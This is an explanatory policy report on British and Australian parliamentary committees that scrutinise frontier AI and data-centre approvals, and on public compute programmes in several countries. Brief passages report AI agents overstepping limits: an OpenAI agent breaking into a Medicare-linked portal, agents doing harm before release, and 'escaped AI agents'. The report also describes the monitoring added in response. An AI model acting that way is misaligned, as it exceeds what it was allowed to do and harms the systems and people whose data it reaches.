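Open Future's broader objection is that building such large sites before demand exists pushes European AI towards methods that need them. The European Parliament doesn't seem to have shared this worry, since its definition would have required every gigafactory to have more than 100,000 processors. If demand is weak, the consortia will lose the most because they have to find buyers for most of the capacity. But the public authorities will have guaranteed to buy their share for five years, even if researchers and small companies don't need that much.

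## What have parliamentary committees in Britain and Australia been able to change?

The British and Australian parliaments did most of their work on frontier AI in 2026 through committees, small groups of members who question witnesses and recommend government action. Committees can make information public and make ministers explain themselves. In Britain, one procedure also gives them a formal part in deciding how the country approves large data centres. But committees cannot pass a law, refuse a budget or stop a data centre, and ministers with a majority in the lower house can usually ignore their advice.

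### How Britain makes a national policy statement

A national policy statement sets the tests for approving nationally important infrastructure, such as a power station or an airport. The Planning Act 2008 lays down the procedure:

1. A minister publishes a draft with an appraisal of its effects on sustainability, consults the public and lays the draft before Parliament.
2. The minister sets a period for scrutiny. If either House passes a resolution about the draft in that period, or a committee of either House makes recommendations, the minister must give Parliament a written response.
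3. The minister lays the final version, and the House of Commons has 21 sitting days to reject it. If it does not, or if it votes to approve the statement sooner, the minister can bring it into force.

MPs cannot amend the final version of a national policy statement, and the House of Lords cannot block it. The last stage can take less than two months. The energy secretary laid three revised energy statements before Parliament on November 13, 2025 and published the final versions on January 6, 2026, according to UK Parliament's *National Policy Statements EN-1, 3 & 5 on energy infrastructure* (2026).

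Once a statement is in force, ministers normally have to decide each application in line with it, unless a project's harms would outweigh its benefits or one of a few other exceptions applies. Suppose a company applies to build a 300-megawatt data centre, and the statement says that England needs more of them. A resident can argue that this one would use too much water, but an argument that the country already has enough data centres would probably fail, because the inspectors who examine the project may disregard objections to the policy itself. Parliament approves the policy in advance but does not vote on the site, and ministers may then apply the policy for years.

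The statement on airports is a useful precedent. In 2018 MPs approved it by 415 votes to 119, which gave a third runway at Heathrow the government's formal support. The transport secretary said he had accepted 24 of the 25 recommendations from the Commons Transport Committee, but the committee's chair disputed this. They could disagree because the Act requires ministers only to respond, not to show which sentences they changed.

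### The draft for data centres

Until January 2026, companies had to apply to the local planning authority to build a data centre in England, whatever the size of the site, according to the law firm Norton Rose Fulbright's *data centres now nationally significant infrastructure projects*. In October 2025 the government proposed regulations that would let developers ask to use the national planning route instead. Both Houses of Parliament had to approve the regulations but could not amend them, according to *National Infrastructure Planning* (2025) on Parallel Parliament, a website that republishes parliamentary records.

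The government had not yet written the policy statement on how to judge such projects. A minister told MPs that the draft would follow shortly after the regulations took effect. Ministers could take the draft into account in their decisions as soon as they had published it, according to Parallel Parliament's *Draft Infrastructure Planning (Business or Commercial Projects) (Amendment) Regulations 2025* (2025).

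A House of Lords committee that checks regulations objected to this order of events. In the Lords debate, one member said that without the statement, neither Parliament nor the public could properly understand how officials would assess applications (Parallel Parliament's *Infrastructure Planning (Business or Commercial Projects) (Amendment) Regulations Debate* (2025)). Parliament approved the regulations anyway. The law firm Pinsent Masons notes the government was also exploring whether it could cut the average time for a national decision from 18 months to 12.

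This was probably Parliament's best chance to insist on seeing the tests first, because ministers needed a vote from both Houses. Once the regulations took effect on January 8, 2026, ministers had less reason to hurry. Another law firm, CMS, pointed out that they missed their own deadline of February to begin consulting on the draft. For more than nine months, developers could apply for the national route although the government had not published even a draft of the policy.

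The Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade finally published its *Draft National Policy Statement for Data Centres* (2026) on October 28. It applies only to England, and the public can comment until January 8, 2027. The Commons set up a special committee to examine the draft, with MPs from seven select committees (the permanent committees that scrutinise government departments and policies). On December 4, the new committee called for evidence by December 21. It blamed the 17-day window on the "short timetable", according to UK Parliament's *National Policy Statement for Data Centres Committee launches call for evidence* (2026).

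The committee, chaired by the Labour MP Toby Perkins, is asking whether 100 megawatts is the right threshold for treating a data centre as nationally significant. Amazon's New Carlisle site in Indiana already has about ten times that much power for its computing hardware. The committee is also asking how new sites would affect electricity prices and water supplies, how officials should assess several data centres in one area, whether host communities would benefit, and whether the government consulted people effectively.

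None of the questions covers who should own the compute, who should use it or whether the public should get a share. Witnesses could raise these points when they discuss national resilience or AI development. But planning decisions are mainly about land, power, water and nearby residents, so a minister who follows the statement may never need to ask which models a company intends to train.

As of December 5 the committee had just begun, so it had not changed the draft. It could still persuade ministers to move the threshold or strengthen the test for clusters of data centres. Its recommendations will have the most influence before ministers settle the final text, because after that MPs can only accept or reject the whole statement, and with a government majority they would probably accept it.

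### From voluntary testing to a power to stop

Other British committees have concentrated on AI models. On September 16, 2026, the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee wrote to the AI minister about regulation. The minister replied a week later that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration" (Narayan, 2026). He enclosed a newspaper article he had written but did not commit to any policy in the letter.

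The committee opened a long-term inquiry into AI safety and governance on October 13. Former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic described the safety concerns that had led them to leave, and MPs immediately put their evidence to representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind. Officials appeared last and, according to Liam Byrne, the Labour MP who chairs the committee, admitted that the government "has still not decided how or when it will act" (UK Parliament's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026)).

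The first report, Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), came out on November 18, five weeks after that hearing. The committee listed ten gaps in British policy. Three of them are especially relevant to the control of frontier development:

- The AI Security Institute, the government body that tests frontier models, has no legal right to see a model and relies on companies to cooperate.
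- Britain has too few controls on what companies do with models during training and internal use.
- Ministers lack powers to restrict or halt a model's deployment.

The second gap matters because models can do harm before release, as OpenAI's agents did in 2026. The committee also acknowledged that American and Chinese companies develop most of the leading models, outside the reach of British law. A British ministry could perhaps ban a dangerous model from the British market, but stopping a training run in Texas would be much harder.

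Byrne's committee said that decisions about acceptable risk "must ultimately rest with Government, accountable to Parliament", but did not ask for a parliamentary vote on each one. America's proposed FRONTIER Act takes a similar approach. Leaving these decisions to ministers is faster than holding a vote, but Parliament must then rely on later scrutiny when a minister decides not to act.

Twelve days after the report, Prime Minister Andy Burnham appeared before the Liaison Committee, a group of committee chairs that questions the prime minister. Byrne asked him about companies using AI to improve AI. Burnham read from a letter he had just received from the AI Security Institute, which said there was evidence that this practice was accelerating AI development. He promised to publish the letter that afternoon. He also told the chairs that humans must always keep control of AI systems (Prime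 Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026).

Byrne (2026), in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*, wrote that his committee's report had set out many of the principles the prime minister picked up. That is plausible, though Byrne has an interest in saying so, and the institute's letter gave Burnham a separate reason to speak. The hearing helped put an official warning on the public record, but announcing a principle at a hearing creates no legal powers. By convention, the government has two months to respond to the ten gaps, which gives it until about January 18.

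### How much does the British government spend?

MPs need to know what the state spends before they can judge whether it is spending too much on one supplier. In June 2026 the Commons science committee published a report on digital government that asked for annual spending figures. Ministers replied that their financial systems do not allow them to publish these figures, and that they would consider how to improve this "over time". UK Parliament's *Government unable to say how much it spends on digital transformation* (2026) records the exchange.

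Digital spending includes much more than compute, such as staff, software and websites. But a government that cannot add it up will probably also struggle to add up its spending on compute, since departments often buy compute as part of wider cloud contracts. The spending plans that MPs vote on are also too broad to show how much goes on compute.

The committee had more success with less awkward requests. Ministers agreed to write a strategy for ending "vendor lock-in", in which a department cannot afford to leave its supplier. They also promised an action plan by the end of 2026 for a team to modernise old systems. But they would not name the public bodies that lack basic protections for their data, and they neither accepted nor rejected advice to use a break clause in a health-data contract with the American company Palantir.

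In July the same committee had warned that Britain had no framework for technology partnerships. According to MLex's *AI sector in UK needs sovereign strategy to avoid tech cutoff* (2026), the committee said recent American restrictions on advanced AI models showed that even an ally could cut Britain off. In November the Lords Science and Technology Committee took up computing infrastructure in a new inquiry, which is too recent to have had much effect.

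The National Audit Office examines public spending for Parliament, and the Commons Public Accounts Committee questions officials about the audit office's findings. In March 2025 the committee warned that old technology and poor data were putting the government's plans for AI at risk, though its inquiry covered the use of AI in public services rather than spending on compute. The Treasury's replies to the committee are unusually useful because they normally include whether the government accepts each recommendation and a target date for those it accepts, so MPs can later check whether it has met them.

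### Australia waits sixteen months for an answer

In November 2024, an Australian Senate committee recommended a dedicated law for high-risk uses of AI that would explicitly cover general-purpose models (Parliament of Australia, *Final report*, 2024). The opposition Coalition, an alliance of the Liberal and National parties, disagreed. In their *Dissenting report*, McGrath and Reynolds argued that any policy should protect security and intellectual property without giving up the opportunities of AI.

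The Labor government took about sixteen months to reply to the committee, although the Senate expects a response within three. In its reply, tabled on April 1, the government said that existing laws would remain the basis for dealing with AI risks (Australian Government, 2026). A new AI Safety Institute, with A$29.8 million over four years, would test frontier models but "will not be a regulator". The government was also working with the states on voluntary principles for data centres.

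By the time it answered the committee, the government had already set out its policy in a National AI Plan, published four months earlier in December 2025, and much of the reply summarised that plan. Replying after sixteen months rather than three made it easier to avoid a direct answer, because people were less likely to remember the committee's proposals and the government could present its own later decisions as the response.

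In May 2026 the Senate ordered another inquiry, into AI and data centres, with a report due by November 16. Its terms of reference included "existing and future deals" between the government and global AI companies (Parliament of Australia's *Artificial intelligence and data centres* (2026)). This gave senators a reason to ask about contracts before ministers signed them, and about the water and electricity that data centres use.

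### The joint committee and the Medicare breach

On August 20, 2026, both Houses of the Australian Parliament set up a Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence. Hastie, Duniam and Violi (2026) announced in *Establishment of a Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence* that the government had agreed to the Coalition's proposal for the committee. An OpenAI agent had broken into a web portal linked to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, in June, but the breach came to light only in September, so it cannot have prompted the Houses to act.

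The committee had little time for such a broad subject, which included national security, productivity, existing laws, copyright and data sovereignty. Submissions were due by September 14 and its report by November 30, according to *From patchwork to playbook*, by the lawyers Webb, Newcomb and colleagues (2026). A petition on the campaign site GetUp objected that this left about 16 working days for submissions. It also claimed that the two major parties had already agreed on the findings, but offered little evidence beyond the schedule and the committee's membership.

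Ministers also acted without waiting for the committee. Webb and colleagues noted a few days after the committee's creation that the government had already announced an Office of AI in the prime minister's department, mandatory standards for AI and legislation for early 2027. In August the National Cabinet, where the prime minister meets state and territory leaders, agreed on mandatory national standards for the energy, water and land use of large data centres (Victorian Government's *The Sustainable Data Centre Action Plan* (2026)). In September the prime minister's department opened its own consultation on AI training and large data centres, *Getting it right* (2026).

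At a hearing on September 18, officials told the committee why the government wanted frontier companies to train their models in Australia, as Information Age's *'Matter of urgency': Govt wants frontier AI training in Australia* (2026) reported. Abigail Bradshaw, head of the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cyber-intelligence agency, said that its access to the most advanced models was "entirely reliant on digital connection with the United States". A senior defence official did not want to depend on technology abroad "where someone can have a bad day and turn it off". An official from the prime minister's department hoped to gain "access and influence" with companies that came.

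These are good reasons to run frontier models in Australia, but weaker reasons to train them there. A military that fears losing its connection needs a copy of a finished model on machines it controls, which takes far fewer chips than a training run. Training in Australia would bring a large investment to which the government could attach conditions, though the company could always choose another country.

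Copyright was the main obstacle. An official from the Attorney-General's Department called it the companies' "key concern", because Australian law prevents them from training models in the country on Australian content without permission. Documents tabled in September showed that the government was considering changing the law, possibly on the condition that companies first sign deals with a substantial number of rights holders. Musicians and writers therefore had a large stake in a policy that appeared to be about infrastructure.

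Bradshaw also revealed that the agency, Australia's main cyber-defence body, was learning about escaped AI agents "largely through media reporting and voluntary conversations". It therefore had no dependable way to find out if an AI system had attacked the country.

### A letter with notes from the prime minister's office

The Queenslander's *AI giants fly in as safety, copyright debates heat up* (2026) reported in early October that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft had sent representatives to appear before the committee. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, repeated the company's apology for the Medicare breach. He said OpenAI had added monitoring that lets staff stop training if a model misuses the internet, and that it would support a law requiring companies to report such incidents.

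The committee did not wait for its final report to give advice. On October 12 it sent Prime Minister Anthony Albanese a letter with more than six pages of recommendations. According to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026), it asked the government to:

- place independent experts inside leading AI companies to report safety findings and incidents;
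- give security agencies early access to new models, as a condition of training them in Australia;
- review the protection of government data immediately;
- review copyright settings so that Australian creators keep control of their work and receive payment;
- establish an ongoing parliamentary inquiry into AI.

The condition on early access covers only companies that want to train in Australia, but an agent trained in America can still attack an Australian website. The proposal for independent experts could also cover companies that train elsewhere, if they accepted the experts at their headquarters. Dario Amodei of Anthropic has suggested giving outside evaluators similar access, though Australia could not easily force an American company to admit them.

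On the day the letter came out, the independent senator David Pocock said the prime minister's office had vetted it. The Queenslander's *‘Political’ concerns after AI inquiry’s letter vetted* (2026) reported that the news agency AAP had seen a marked-up copy, in which a senior adviser had made several suggestions and written "fine" beside some of the text. Pocock feared the committee's work was serving "a political purpose" rather than providing "genuine parliamentary scrutiny". The co-chairs, Jo Briskey of Labor and Jonno Duniam of the Liberals, insisted the committee was still working independently. Briskey said its members had reached consensus on the letter, although some disagreed with the overall approach.

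The marked-up copy is good evidence that the adviser saw a draft and commented on it, but it does not show how much the comments changed. Committees often talk to governments because they want ministers to act on their advice. But parliaments normally keep committee drafts confidential, partly so that members can agree on criticism before its targets see it. If the prime minister's office could remove an unwelcome request in advance, the public would never learn that the committee had wanted to make it. If the committee only made requests that the office had already marked "fine", the government's later agreement would be weak evidence of the committee's influence.

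### The final report and Pocock's dissent

The committee's final report, published in late November, made more than 40 recommendations. The committee supported data centres and frontier training in Australia, according to Telecompaper's *Australian AI committee backs data centre investment and local compute*. In return, it wanted some computing capacity reserved for domestic use, conditions on companies that train advanced models, and national standards for energy, water and effects on local communities.

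Reserved compute resembles the access time the European Union will receive from its gigafactories, except that European authorities have to pay for theirs. Requiring the reservation as a condition of approval could cost the Australian treasury less, because the company would have to build it into its business plan. The reservation's value would depend on how much compute is set aside, at what price, and who allocates it. If only large banks could afford it, for example, it would do little for universities or hospitals.

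The committee also recommended an AI Safety Regulator and a dedicated parliamentary committee to keep monitoring AI. Dynamic Business' *Parliament wants Australia to go its own way on AI* notes that the committee acknowledged the prime minister had already raised the regulator on November 10, when he announced mandatory safety and security protections. On copyright, the committee proposed a mechanism to help creators get paid when companies train AI on their work, with penalties for non-compliance. In *The certainty AI companies want is called a licence*, the music rights organisation APRA AMCOS welcomed the finding that creators must keep control.

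Pocock wrote a 69-page dissent. CPA's *Pocock*, an article in the newspaper of the Communist Party of Australia, describes his main proposals. He wants a 5% levy on data-centre revenue and a pause on all approvals until strict rules are in force. The rules would ban gas as a site's main source of power, require new renewable energy, protect a role for local government and eventually apply to existing sites. He also opposes any change to copyright law without full public consultation and the consent of most rights holders.

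Under the levy, a site with A$1 billion in yearly revenue would pay A$50 million, even if it made a loss. That would make the tax hard to avoid through accounting, but it could discourage new sites that take years to become profitable. Pocock's opponents would probably reply that money and influence will go elsewhere if Australia pauses. He argues that the promised "leverage" is unrealistic and that communities already face harms such as fewer new homes and higher building prices.

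Both sides want national rules for data centres, but they differ mainly over whether Australia should keep approving sites while it writes them. Britain chose to keep approving sites when it opened its national planning route without a policy statement. The nine-month gap that followed suggests that Pocock's worry is reasonable. Companies that get approval before the rules exist may argue that later conditions are unfair.

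### Timing, information and independence

The Australian committee's October letter was better timed than its final report. The letter reached the prime minister four weeks before he announced mandatory protections, while the report came about two weeks after the announcement. In Britain, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published its list of ten gaps while the government was still deciding whether to legislate. The special committee on data centres has a firm legal role, but it began after developers had gained access to the national route.

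Committees in both countries questioned the leading companies in public and got apologies, explanations and some promises, but they relied heavily on the companies' cooperation. A committee in London or Canberra would find it very hard to make a Californian company hand over its internal records. Officials could not fill the gap because the companies had not told them everything either. Mandatory incident reporting in both countries would help committees only if regulators published the reports or shared them with members. British MPs do have good independent help with the physical infrastructure. *Data centres* (Clark, Woodhouse and colleagues, 2026), a House of Commons Library briefing, covers planning, energy, water and resilience.

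Committee members from the governing party can still criticise their own ministers. Seven of the eleven members of Byrne's committee belong to Labour, the governing party, yet they told the government it was not ready to manage the risks. One reason may be that MPs elect the chairs of most select committees by secret ballot, so those chairs do not owe their jobs to the prime minister. In Australia, agreement between the major parties made the joint committee's advice harder for a future government of either side to dismiss. That agreement also left out people who disagreed with both parties about bringing frontier training to the country, and Pocock had to make their case in a dissent.

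### Which recommendations did governments adopt?

The British and Australian governments had accepted little that was both new and binding by December 5, 2026.

| Recommendation | Committee | What the government did |
|---|---|---|
| Strategy to end vendor lock-in | Commons science committee, June 2026 | Agreed |
| Annual figures for digital spending | Commons science committee, June 2026 | Said its systems could not produce them |
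| Legal powers over frontier models | Commons business committee, November 2026 | Backed human control in principle; formal reply due in January |
| Dedicated law for high-risk AI | Australian Senate committee, November 2024 | Relied on existing laws in April 2026; announced mandatory protections in November |
| National data-centre standards | Australian joint committee, November 2026 | Had already agreed to them with the states in August |
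| AI Safety Regulator | Australian joint committee, November 2026 | Had already announced plans on November 10 |
| Reserved compute, training conditions, permanent AI committee | Australian joint committee, November 2026 | Considering them |

The clearest change of direction came in Australia. In April the government said its new safety institute would not be a regulator, but in November the prime minister proposed creating one. The joint committee may have helped by questioning OpenAI in public and asking for outside checks in October. But by August, before the committee held its hearings, the government had already promised mandatory standards, and the Medicare breach would have put pressure on ministers even without an inquiry. The Senate committee had called for binding rules in 2024, before any such incident had embarrassed the government.

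A duty to reply helps most when the reply is specific. The British planning minister must by law answer the special committee, but can do so without changing the statement. Most other British committees rely on the convention that ministers reply within two months. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) gave ministers until mid-November to answer its call for immediate action on AI. The science committee's June report shows that answers can be uneven. Ministers agreed to some proposals but failed to address others, including one for a senior official to lead digital work across government.

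A committee's follow-up may matter as much as the first reply it receives. Byrne's inquiry will stay open, and the committee plans to track what ministers and companies promised. Australia's joint committee was temporary, and select committees there normally dissolve once they have reported. Unless Parliament creates the permanent committee that the joint committee recommended, other members will have to check whether the promised regulator opens, whether the public receives any of the reserved compute, and whether security agencies see new models early.

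## Do publicly funded computing centres put the public in charge?

A government with its own accelerators can decide who uses them, rather than relying on a parliamentary committee to ask companies how they use theirs. Several democracies now fund public compute, meaning computing capacity that a government owns, pays for or buys for users it selects. Most of those users are researchers and start-ups, chosen mainly by officials and other researchers.

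### What supporters of public AI ask for

The essay *Public AI* describes three features of a public AI system. Anyone can use and inspect its components, it serves a stated public purpose such as health care or education, and the public controls it through collective decisions. Supporters of public AI want governments to make sure that at least one fully open model stays close to the frontier, as the longer white paper behind the essay explains. They don't want to compete with commercial systems for customers.

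The white paper also ranks projects on a six-level scale of how public they are. A company's free software tool is at the bottom. Government-funded supercomputers are at level three, with "moderate to high public control". Spain's Alia, a family of models built with public data on public machines, is at the top. The scale helps show where a project still depends on companies, but it can make public ownership look like public control, since a state could own every chip and still leave all the decisions to one minister.

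People also disagree about what "public" means. *Computing Commons* (Davies and Vipra, 2025), a report for the Ada Lovelace Institute, compares several definitions. The Mozilla Foundation emphasises uses that companies neglect, the Public AI Network wants everyone to have a chance to shape development, and the think tank Common Wealth argues that the public should own AI itself. The report's own definition covers any scheme that uses government funds to give particular groups access to compute. All the programmes below meet that definition, which is much easier to meet than the others.

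### Four ways to spend the money

Davies and Vipra interviewed more than 20 policymakers and experts and sorted public compute into four kinds:

- **General direct provision:** large public supercomputers serve many kinds of science, like those of the US Energy Department. The money may be spread too thinly across different types of computing.
- **AI-focused direct provision:** the state pays for machines designed for AI, as Britain does. This can entrench the dominant chip suppliers unless the government also does something about the market.
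- **Decentralised provision:** public money supports a network of smaller centres, which may be privately owned. Nobody has yet shown that this works at national scale with very large investments.
- **Market-based provision:** the state pays part of a user's bill at a commercial provider, as India does. This may simply subsidise companies that were already dominant.

In all four cases, suppliers may capture much of the value. If a university spends a £100,000 voucher with a cloud company, the researchers get their results, but the company gets the money and a customer whose software now runs on its system. A publicly owned machine at least leaves the state with a building and the right to choose the users. But the state still has to buy the chips, and Nvidia's chips need Nvidia's own software.

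Governments can use their purchases to help new suppliers. Britain plans to spend £750 million on a new AI supercomputer. DSIT's *Expression of Interest* (2026), a notice from what was then the science department, allocates about £150 million to new kinds of chips that run finished models and another £250 million to other specialised hardware. The remaining £350 million has to cover both equipment from established vendors and the data centre. Splitting the money this way might do more to loosen Nvidia's hold on the market than spending it all on Nvidia's chips.

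### Five national programmes

| Programme | Who sets the budget | Who chooses the users | What it has produced |
|---|---|---|---|
| US National AI Research Resource | National Science Foundation (NSF), within what Congress appropriates | NSF and its partners | Access for about 900 teams |
| Britain's AI Research Resource | Ministers, within totals the Commons votes | Research officials and the ministry, usually after peer review | Supercomputers at Bristol and Cambridge |
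| Swiss AI Initiative | Federal universities and the national supercomputing centre | Scientific and technical reviewers | The open Apertus models |
| IndiaAI Mission | Cabinet, with money voted by parliament | IndiaAI, under the IT ministry | Subsidised chips and support for 12 model builders |
| South Korea's model contest | Science ministry, with money from the National Assembly | Ministry, after scoring by judges | Several large open-weight models |

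The US National AI Research Resource began as a pilot in January 2024 and was due to expire two years later, according to GovExec (2026). In September 2026 the NSF gave it a permanent operations centre, run by the San Diego Supercomputer Center. *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (Bruch, 2026) reports an award of $35 million over five years. At New Carlisle's cost per chip, that would buy the equivalent of about 700 H100s, but the award doesn't cover hardware. The programme relies on machines at federal agencies and universities, and on contributions from more than 25 private partners, including Nvidia, OpenAI and Microsoft. A company that donates computing time has a large say in what researchers get. The new centre must set up a user forum, where researchers can raise complaints.

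Britain's largest public machine, Isambard-AI in Bristol, has 5,448 Nvidia superchips, according to *Isambard-AI and Zenith AIRR supercomputers* by UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the main public funder of research. In April 2026 a minister told an MP that the government would invest up to £2 billion in public compute by 2030 and expand the AI Research Resource twentyfold, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The ministry will keep control of the access policy for the new £750 million machine, whichever institution hosts it.

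Demand far exceeds supply. A separate route serves start-ups backed by Sovereign AI, the government's AI investment unit. In its first three months, that route received over 200 applications for more than 67 million GPU hours, according to Sovereign AI's *We're DOUBLING Compute Access for the UK's Most Ambitious AI Startups* (2026). A GPU hour is one accelerator working for one hour. Isambard-AI could supply only about 48 million in a year, even if every chip ran day and night.

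The Swiss AI Initiative started in December 2023 with over 10 million GPU hours on Alps, the national supercomputer, and 20 million francs from the federal universities and research institutes, according to its *4th Large Project Call*. Switzerland's parliament funds these institutions. Swiss voters decide many issues by referendum, but they cannot call one on federal spending.

According to EPFL's *Swiss AI Initiative*, external reviewers judge large projects on scientific excellence, the team, the expected impact and whether one year is long enough. Two reviewers from the supercomputing centre check that the software is ready to run efficiently. The lead applicant must work at a Swiss public research institution. Companies and charities may join a project but cannot use the machine.

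The best-known result is Apertus, a family of models that the federal universities in Zurich and Lausanne developed with the centre. The researchers publish the weights, training data, code and methods, along with a charter of principles for the models' behaviour. Version 1.5, from October 2026, can also interpret images and sound. Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *Apertus 1.5* that fully open models still trail those whose developers release only the weights. In one test of retrieving information from very long texts, their 70-billion-parameter model scored 65.9%, while an Alibaba model with less than half as many parameters scored 94.9%.

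The Indian government's IndiaAI Mission has a budget of more than ₹100 billion, and most of its chips belong to private cloud companies that bid to join. In March 2025 the average winning price was ₹115 per GPU hour, and the government offered to pay 40% of eligible users' bills, according to a ministerial answer in the Rajya Sabha (2025), the upper house of parliament. Users now pay about ₹65 per GPU hour, less than a dollar. The government can pay the whole bill for start-ups that build foundation models (large, general-purpose AI models), according to Outlook Business' *Govt Offers 100% Subsidy under IndiaAI Mission to Start-ups*. PIB, the government's press office, reports that officials selected 12 such developers from more than 500 proposals.

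India is unusually open about who benefits. IndiaAI's public register, *Number of Our Users*, lists each applicant, the number and type of chips, the supplier and the subsidy. The subsidies add up to about ₹13.3 billion. But the headline number of chips overstates how many are in use. A minister told parliament in March 2026 that the mission had 38,231 chips, according to the Lokmat Times (2026). The website veda.ng relays press figures from an IndiaAI letter to suppliers: 33,099 chips committed, 12,638 assigned to users and only 7,418 in use.

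In August 2025 South Korea's science ministry chose five teams to build national foundation models and planned to eliminate some at regular intervals until two remained. Judges scored the models on benchmarks, expert opinion and users' experience. The teams also had to develop their own models rather than adapt foreign ones. In January 2026 the ministry dropped Naver Cloud, part of one of the country's largest technology companies, for using a ready-made component from Alibaba. Naver accepted the result. The ministry also dropped NC AI because of its score. Naver and another contestant, SK Telecom, had also rented chips to the government for rival teams to use, so a company could earn money from the contest even if it lost.

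### One request for computing time

Suppose a materials scientist at a British university wanted a million GPU hours in the summer of 2026. UKRI's *AI open access call* (2026) offered up to 8 million hours on Isambard-AI, with a maximum of 1.4 million per project. The request would have gone through these steps:

1. The scientist, who must be at least a lecturer or the equivalent, applies online by July 17. The award is computing time only, with no money for staff.
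2. UKRI checks that the project is eligible and within the scope of the call. The priority areas, which include fusion energy, medical research and materials science, come from the government's strategy for AI in science.
3. Other applicants review the proposal. Each applicant receives up to five rival proposals and has three to four weeks to give each one between one and five stars, with written comments. Anyone who misses the deadline has their own proposal rejected automatically.
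4. The reviewers apply four criteria: fit with the priorities and credible results; ambition or novelty; earlier use of such chips and a clear need for more; and responsible research.
5. UKRI sorts the proposals into three tiers. The top tier has priority. If there isn't enough time left for every good proposal, a partly random draw decides between them.
6. Officials from UKRI and the ministry make the final decision.
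7. If successful, the scientist can start from August 24, within a usage quota. The officials can later pause the project for "high priority projects and urgent national requirements".

UKRI separates the groups of reviewers so that nobody can improve their own ranking by marking down a rival. It also bans reviewers from using generative AI to keep the proposals confidential. The lottery is easy to defend because reviewers often cannot reliably tell two good proposals apart, and a draw at least treats them equally.

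The criterion on earlier use favours people who have already had access to such chips. A smaller route partly corrects for this by giving newcomers priority for awards of up to 10,000 hours. Officials review the proposals for this route themselves, and one criterion is whether the project supports government policy.

UKRI's *Make a complaint* says funding decisions are final, so a rejected scientist cannot appeal against one but can complain that officials broke the rules. If UKRI rejects the complaint twice, the scientist can ask an MP to refer it to the ombudsman. This process does not help a member of the public who thinks the machine should be used to study air pollution instead of fusion.

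### Who can change the rules?

Under a stricter test that Garrido-Merchán takes from Elinor Ostrom's work on shared resources, most people affected by the rules should be able to take part in changing them. He thinks this most clearly distinguishes a commons from a company, whose owners set the rules, and from a regulator, which applies a statute.

None of the five programmes puts the public in charge. Britain's peer review comes closest, and UKRI's *Distributed peer review applicant and reviewer guidance* suggests that it could make reviewing "more democratic". But the reviewers are the applicants themselves, a small group of specialists who apply criteria that officials wrote. The American user forum will gather users' opinions without giving them a vote, and the Swiss reviewers are experts chosen for their scientific judgement.

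The public has indirect control. Ministers in Britain, India and South Korea decide what the programmes are for, and voters can remove their governments. The British power to pause projects would let a minister redirect Isambard-AI in an emergency, which no minister can do with Amazon's site in Indiana. Legislatures can also refuse the next round of funding. This is ordinary representative government, which gives the public much more control than it has over a private data centre, but less than the collective decision-making that supporters of public AI describe.

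Letting more people decide would have drawbacks. Few voters could judge whether a fusion simulation will run efficiently, and a public vote on every project would leave expensive chips idle. A legislature could avoid both problems by debating the priorities every few years while scientists continue to assess individual proposals. It would also need to know who had received computing time, and other countries could copy India's register to provide that information.

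### A frontier site could do this in a weekend

For comparison, the table shows how long New Carlisle would take to supply the same amount of computing. The calculation uses Epoch AI's estimate of 818,000 H100-equivalents and counts each public GPU hour as one H100 hour.

| Computing time | GPU hours | Time at New Carlisle |
|---|---|---|
| Largest award to one project in the British call | 1.4 million | 1 hour 43 minutes |
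| Everything offered in the British call | 8 million | 10 hours |
| Everything awarded in Switzerland's third large call | 8.5 million | 10 hours |
| Isambard-AI for a whole year | 48 million | 2.4 days |
| Three months of requests from British start-ups | 67 million | 3.4 days |

Training Apertus shows the same gap. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter for each token (a word or part of one). The first Apertus model had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens, so it needed about 6 × 10²⁴ operations. At full theoretical speed, New Carlisle could do that in about an hour. The 10²⁷-operation run that would take New Carlisle a week would occupy all of Isambard-AI for almost three years.

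The planned expansions will not close the gap. If Britain expands to 20 times Isambard-AI's present computing capacity by 2030, it will have the equivalent of about 109,000 H100s, roughly an eighth of what New Carlisle had in October 2026. The new British supercomputer will draw 20 to 30 megawatts, compared with more than 1,000 at New Carlisle.

Better methods may let public developers do more with less compute. Supporters of public AI point to R1, a 2025 model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which performed well with less compute than many American laboratories used. But frontier companies can adopt the same methods and still have far more chips. Public centres therefore give their users a smaller, separate research capacity and have almost no direct influence on what OpenAI or Anthropic trains next.

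### Why a smaller capacity can still be useful

Xu and colleagues argue that models built in the open by public institutions are "the alternative to dependence on a few providers". This can be partly true even if Apertus isn't the best model, because a ministry could run it on its own machines without sending citizens' data abroad, and no foreign company could switch it off. Current AI, an international partnership, has already built an experimental public chatbot on Apertus, according to EPFL.

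An open model can also give legislators evidence that doesn't come from a company. The Apertus team trained only on openly available data and excluded websites whose owners had opted out, even when the opt-out came after the pages were collected. In Australia's dispute over copyright and AI training, a legislator can point to Apertus as a working model built under stricter rules, though a company could fairly reply that it performs worse than the best models.

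South Korea's contest showed how openness helps outsiders check what developers say. Several teams published their weights during the first round, and independent engineers compared them with foreign models. The engineers found an Alibaba component in Naver's model before the ministry ruled on it. When a critic accused the start-up Upstage of copying a Chinese model, Upstage opened its training records to public inspection, and the critic withdrew the charge and apologised. Outsiders could not have established either fact with a closed model.

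*AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (Stinckwich, Wong and colleagues, 2026), a United Nations University report, warns in its foreword that a model can be legally open yet out of reach for most people, because the data, compute and skills needed to use it are concentrated elsewhere. Public computing centres help by training people and lending them machines. But if hospitals and schools still prefer a more capable commercial model, Apertus will give the public a fallback but change little about the systems people use every day.

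The strongest democratic argument for public compute is probably that it helps independent researchers check frontier models. The smallest award in the British call, 50,000 GPU hours, would provide about 70 chips for a month, enough to run at least one copy of a large model. Getting the model is harder, since even Britain's AI Security Institute has no legal right to demand one.

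## Would public shares in AI companies give the public a say?

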